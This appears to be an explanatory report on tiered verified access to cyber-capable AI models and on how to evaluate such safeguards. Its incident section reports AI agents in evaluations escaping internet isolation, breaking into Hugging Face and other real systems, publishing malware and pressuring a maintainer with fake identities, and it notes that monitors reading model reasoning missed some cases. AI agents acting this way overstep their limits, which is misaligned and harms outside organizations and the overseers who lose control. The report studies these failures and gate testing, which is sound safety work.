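Anthropic loosens the cyber safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models to a degree that depends on the user's tier. Fable isn't included, so approved users who want a model of that class use Mythos. The safeguards for biology and other subjects stay in place. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. Red Team users still face real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

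At OpenAI, the effect of approval depends more on the model. Blue approval reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It reduces them on GPT-6 Astra only if the organization also has Red approval, and it has no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. A malware analyst with Blue access may have to choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one with fewer refusals. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, includes its Mythos models. Red approval reduces refusals on OpenAI's newer models and adds access to the specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber model, but organizations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of blocked activities for each tier, but it warns that safeguards may still stop requests that appear high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous.

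Anthropic's programme covers its own apps and API, Claude Platform on AWS and Google Cloud, Google Cloud's Agent Platform, and Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, it is currently open only to organizations exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rules. Some third-party tools offer the first two tiers. OpenAI's programme covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, the Responses API, and Amazon Bedrock, which offers fewer models.

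Approval alone is often not enough, because at both companies an organization's administrator usually has to switch on access for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, the user must also turn on a setting that is off by default. An approved analyst can therefore still get an ordinary block because of a configuration mistake.

OpenAI tells users whose clearly defensive requests are blocked to contact support and send the exact message, the model's name, the time and a short description of the task with confidential details removed. On its programme page, Anthropic tells blocked users to check their settings and whether their work falls within their tier, but the page describes no way to appeal a single block.

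Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. In August, OpenAI ruled out retries and appeals. By late November, it allowed another attempt if the verification process offered one, but support staff still could not override or explain a decision.

### What the tiers let through

Neither company's programme pages give the share of applications rejected, the average time to approval or the rate of false blocks after approval. The best available figures show how much offensive work each tier permits. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Anthropic ran each challenge five times with each tier's safeguards.

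| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Without approval, the gate blocked every attempt on its first prompt. With Defense Access, it blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. These operations seem to go beyond what Defense Access is meant to allow, so the 46 blocks are probably correct and the four successes are probably misses. All four could have come from the same challenge, so the result is weak evidence of the miss rate on other tasks. It also doesn't show how often the gate blocks malware analysis or incident response, the tasks Defense Access is for.

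ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 percent of the time with no safeguards and 68 percent of the time with Red Team Access. On tasks like these, the gate therefore provides almost no protection against a Red Team user, so Anthropic has to rely on its initial checks and later monitoring.

### Researchers without credentials

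Many independent security researchers have no employer or formal qualification to prove what they do. Both companies accept individuals, but only in the lower tier. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and a description of their work, but doesn't require a security certificate. However, according to Help Net Security's report on the October expansion, eligible individuals have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which a beginner wouldn't have.

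A greater difficulty is that validating a flaw often requires an exploit. Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities, but exploit development requires the higher tier, Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Anthropic's programme page doesn't define the boundary between the two activities. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document recent work.

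OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and doesn't offer the programme in every region. Mistakes can also exclude people who qualify. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher reports that Anthropic approved him instantly but OpenAI repeatedly turned him down, even though its identity check had succeeded. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after finding an error in its verification process. One of them writes in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that he reapplied as instructed and was found ineligible. These two individual complaints don't show how often such mistakes happen.

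### Approval during an incident

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although it says Red Team reviews currently take longer. OpenAI gives no target. Some approvals are much faster; a researcher quoted by AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. But the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several systems over a weekend, so much of an attack could happen during even a two-day wait.

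Companies with a security team can apply for access before an attack, but a small firm may not realize that it needs access until someone breaks in. Anthropic gives applicants for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for during the review. Neither company's programme pages describe a faster procedure for an attack in progress. Such a procedure would be risky, because an attacker could also claim to have an emergency.

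### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

An attacker who steals an approved account gets the access that came with it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

In the example with 1,000 users, verification costs less than blocking everyone as long as fewer than 40 attackers have approved accounts. If each answer to an attacker did 190 times as much harm as a false block, instead of 19 times, the limit would be four. In general, the number of attackers with access has to stay below

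A · L / H

where A is the number of approved legitimate users, L is the loss from one false block and H is the harm from one answer to an attacker. Tiers that permit more dangerous work therefore need stricter checks and better protection against theft.

The programmes roughly follow this pattern. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication for Defense Access. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses registered in advance.

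These measures help show who is using the model, but not whether the user has permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test beforehand. The gate can't check this from the conversation, so a dishonest employee of an approved company could use the model to attack someone else's system.

### Private companies as judges

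Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic says its decisions depend on factors including an organization's main business, its legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

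Developers can reply that somebody has to decide, and that the alternative for most users is a gate that treats everyone as a possible attacker. An applicant turned down by one company can try another. Neither argument removes the conflict of interest when a developer sells its own security products. Anthropic offers Claude Security and also decides which other security companies may build products on its less restricted models. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. The US government takes part in every Specialized Access review, which adds outside scrutiny but may not reassure applicants from other countries.

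Attackers can avoid all of these checks by using open-weight models, just as the Hugging Face responders turned to them after providers blocked their requests. This weakens the case for any gate, though less for verified access than for blocking everyone. If hosted models are more capable, blocking everyone leaves attackers and defenders with the same open models, while verified access gives approved defenders something better. If open models are just as capable, the application process mostly burdens defenders.

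### Restricting what the user receives

A developer can avoid some of these decisions by limiting the kind of output a user can get. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, because an attacker can steer it toward harmful uses. In a product that returns only suggested patches or security alerts, the user can't ask the model for an exploit. A hospital could use such a product even if no one on its staff would qualify for Red Team Access.

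The output can still help an attacker. A suggested patch reveals where a flaw is, and anyone can download the code of an open-source program and have it scanned. A fixed format also works better for routine work than for unusual incidents, where responders may need to ask questions the product's designers didn't anticipate.

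## How can security evaluations be run, and the gate itself be tested?

A gate also distorts security researchers' measurements of what models can do, because a cyber test of Fable 5 largely measures its fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic published results for Opus 4.8 and for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without safeguards. The difference between those results indicates how much a Fable 5 score can differ from the underlying model's ability.

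| Test | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs made to crash, or worse | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gap is under six percentage points on CyberGym and almost 80 on the Firefox test, so adding a fixed amount to the gated product's score cannot correct it. The score can also combine the work of two models, because the gate may flag a run only after many turns, as it did on ExploitBench. If fallback is on, Opus 4.8 would then finish the work that Fable 5 started. Otherwise, the run would stop at the block and count as a failure. Evaluators who test the product should therefore log which model answered each turn, which Anthropic's interfaces report.

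Evaluators need to test the model and the product separately. A test of the model without its gate measures what approved users could do with it, and what an attacker could do after getting past the gate or stealing the weights. A test of the product measures what the public gets.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still runs the first kind of test with safeguards off. In December 2026 it published results for three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. No people or AI systems responded to alarms on the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test is evidence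 of what the two newer models can do against such a network, but it doesn't measure how much of that ability a member of the public could get through OpenAI's safeguards.

Most outside researchers can't switch a gate off, although organizations with Anthropic's Red Team Access can nearly do so. Researchers without that access can test open-weight models on their own machines, or test the gated product and report the result as a measurement of the product.

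### What happened with the safeguards off

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models in their cyber evaluations had acted against real organizations or people.

In OpenAI's case, the attacker that broke into Hugging Face turned out to be a group of AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation.

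OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Irregular, the testing company behind the five-rating framework for refusals, had built the test environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

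In September, Anthropic (2026) corrected this account, adding a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning treated the real targets as part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

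AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models between July 25 and 28. In every run, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

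Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so its rate was 21 percent. This isn't comparable to Anthropic's much lower rate of six in 141,006, because AISI gave the models internet access and some misleading task instructions. The nine runs also weren't independent, since some agents reused material that earlier ones left behind.

### Changes to isolation, monitoring and authorization

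Evaluators still need to run tests with the gate off, despite these incidents. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, but the same classifiers flagged almost every ExploitBench run. Leaving them on would also stop the measurement, so evaluators have to contain the model by other means.

OpenAI is moving risky work to more isolated sandboxes (closed computing environments) and has added network controls so that one compromised task can't open a path to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) requires outside evaluators, by default, to use a sandbox with no internet access and to check it before every evaluation. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access.

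All three organizations are adding monitoring that can interrupt a run. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning can fail. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore requires outside evaluators to monitor the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning.

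**Authorization.** Under the same rules, each prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. Evaluators should write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("you have no internet access"), because a claim can turn out to be false. OpenAI has clarified who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

Written limits don't work equally well for all models. When Anthropic replayed parts of its July incidents with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But when AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 in replays that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate didn't fall (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for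 three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026). The replays started from a point in the original run, so 83 percent isn't the chance that a new evaluation goes wrong, but it suggests that evaluators can't rely on instructions alone.

The choice of tasks also affects the risk. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Anthropic now tells evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, and AISI is adding similar checks. Solvability is difficult to confirm for tests at the limit of what models can do. For example, the network in AISI's December test had no planted attack path, so there was no intended solution to check beforehand.

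Evaluators can also leave on the safeguards that don't interfere with the measurement. OpenAI found that the instructions and software environment of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation by a factor of more than 100. An evaluator could keep both, switch off only the cyber gate, and use harmless tasks to check whether the instructions and environment change the model's performance.

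Outside reviewers can examine incidents only within the limits they are given. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of July 7 to 13. But OpenAI's account mentions warning signs in late May and agent activity inside its network until July 19. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, allows access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

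### Requests for testing the gate

A test of the gate, by contrast, measures how often it blocks legitimate work and how often it lets harmful requests through. Weaknesses in the published studies suggest what such a test should include.

The core of the test set should be matched pairs of legitimate and harmful requests on the same topic, because they show whether a gate responds mainly to topic, as Schwarz's first probes did. Working defenders should write the legitimate requests because they know what real ones contain, such as thousands of lines of an attacker's commands followed by a short question. A second defender should label every request without seeing the first label.

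The two texts in a pair can still differ in style, as Schwarz's did. Testers can check for this by training a classifier on half of the pairs, using only word or character counts, and running it on the other half. If the classifier does much better than chance, a gate could also pass the test by relying on style.

Testers should report results separately for requests that defenders and attackers would word identically, such as a bare request for an exploit. The gate's results on these requests reflect the developer's policy, and the number of defenders who send them indicates how many people need verified access.

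Testers also need to reword each harmful request in several ways, to expose a gate that depends on vocabulary or form. Someone has to check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. Suppose testers reword 100 harmful requests and 20 become harmless by accident. The gate stops 60 of the 80 that are still harmful and correctly passes the 20 harmless ones. Without the check, the testers would count all 40 passed requests as misses and report a miss rate of 40 percent. The true rate is 25 percent, because the gate missed 20 of the 80 harmful requests.

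Testers should reword the legitimate requests too. If a malware analyst's request passes in plain language but not in the usual technical terms, the vocabulary caused the false block. Testers also need to resend some requests unchanged, because a model may answer on the second try anyway. Testers can publish the rates and keep the successful wordings private to avoid helping attackers.

### Fixed thresholds and separate results

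Before the test, the developer should record the threshold, the versions of the model and classifiers, and the rule that combines the layers. This record exposes a gate that does well only because someone adjusted it to the test. Choosing the best of several versions after seeing the results also makes the gate look better than it is. Suppose ten versions each wrongly block 5 percent of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent. In a test with 100 legitimate requests, the best version has a 72 percent chance of blocking two or fewer, so the developer could report a rate of 2 percent or less when the true rate is 5 percent.

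The developer also has to report both errors at the same threshold, so that readers can see whether a reduction in one error came from an increase in the other. Google's Gemini probe, for example, had a 2 percent false-block rate on short hard negatives at one setting and a 42 percent miss rate on rewritten attacks at the other. Reporting those two figures together would describe a performance that the probe did not achieve at either setting.

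Testers should measure false blocks per session as well as per request, because even a low rate per request can interrupt most long sessions. They should run whole tasks, such as a log review with an agent, and report the share of sessions with at least one false block and the share that the user couldn't finish. They should count sessions that end in a fallback answer separately from those that stop completely.

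Evaluations should report results separately for incident responders, malware analysts, penetration testers and verified users, because an average across all users can hide the fact that one group is locked out.

### Authorized attackers and appeals

A fixed set of requests can't represent an attacker who revises a request after each block, so a test also needs people and automated systems that try to get past the gate with the developer's permission. The permission should name the accounts, tasks and target systems, because the developer's monitoring may otherwise suspend the testers' accounts. The targets should be machines set up for the test, since testers could otherwise attack real systems. Testers should report their findings to the developer first.

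Government bodies already do some of this work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits testing by both bodies with materially improving the company's security.

The developer should state before testing what would count as a failure. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Whether they did so in AISI's test depends on whether a single answer to an offensive cyber question counts as a failure, or only a completed long task. A useful report gives separate results for single answers, partial attacks and complete attacks, along with the number of hours the testers spent and attempts they made.

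The tasks also have to be ones the model could do without the gate, as in Anthropic's tests. Otherwise, tasks the model fails because it lacks the ability will be counted as tasks the gate blocked.

A record of appeals can reveal false blocks on kinds of work that the test didn't cover. It should include the number of blocks, appeals and reversals, the time each decision took, and the user group. Appeals give only a minimum for the number of errors. If a gate blocks 1,000 requests, users appeal 50 of those blocks and reviewers correctly reverse 40, at least 4 percent of the blocks were wrong. The real share could be much higher, because an analyst in the middle of an incident may switch to another model instead of appealing. Reviewing a random sample of the 950 blocks that weren't appealed would give a better estimate.

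Nobody appeals when the gate lets a harmful request through, and sampling finds few of these misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 security requests with 100 harmful ones, the selected Gemini probe passed 42 harmful requests along with about 93,000 legitimate ones. A reviewer would have to examine more than 2,000 passed requests to find one miss on average, which is another reason to test the gate with known harmful requests.

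### How many cases a test needs

A test without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ 3.0, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
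|---|---|
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One of Schwarz's probes blocked all 70 harmful requests in the main set of matched pairs. Even if those 70 were a random sample of independent requests, the probe could still miss about 4 percent of such requests. To support a claim that its miss rate is below 0.1 percent, a developer needs about 3,000 cases with no misses. One miss raises that number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

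A good gate can also fail this test by chance. A gate with a true false-block rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of handling 3,000 legitimate requests without blocking any. The developer would have to plan a larger test or accept a weaker claim.

Showing that a gate is bad takes far fewer cases than showing that it is good. If a gate wrongly blocks 20 of 100 requests from incident responders, its true rate of wrongful blocks for that group is probably between 13 and 29 percent. A security team could run a test of that size on its own work in a few days. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent for each of three groups (incident responders, malware analysts and penetration testers) would take at least 9,000 requests in total. At ten minutes per request, experts would need at least 1,500 hours to write and label them.

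The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is often wrong. If testers write m similar requests from each log or flaw, and the results within such a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 3,000 requests from 100 logs, m is 30. If ρ is 0.5, the requests give about as much information as 194 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to about 1.5 percent. The 410 ExploitBench runs cover 41 flaws, so their effective sample size is between 41 and 410. For a given budget, testers therefore learn more by spreading requests across many logs than by taking many from a few.

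Results of attacks on the gate need particular caution. Participants in Anthropic's private bug bounty made 2,000 submissions without success. If these were independent attempts of equal quality, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 0.15 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 such attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chance can rise with each attempt.

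The same arithmetic applies to evaluations with the safeguards off. Anthropic's first search found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator who reviewed 10,000 independent runs would have a 65 percent chance of finding none. Four of the six runs came from the same evaluation, so the chance of finding none in a smaller collection of evaluations was probably higher.
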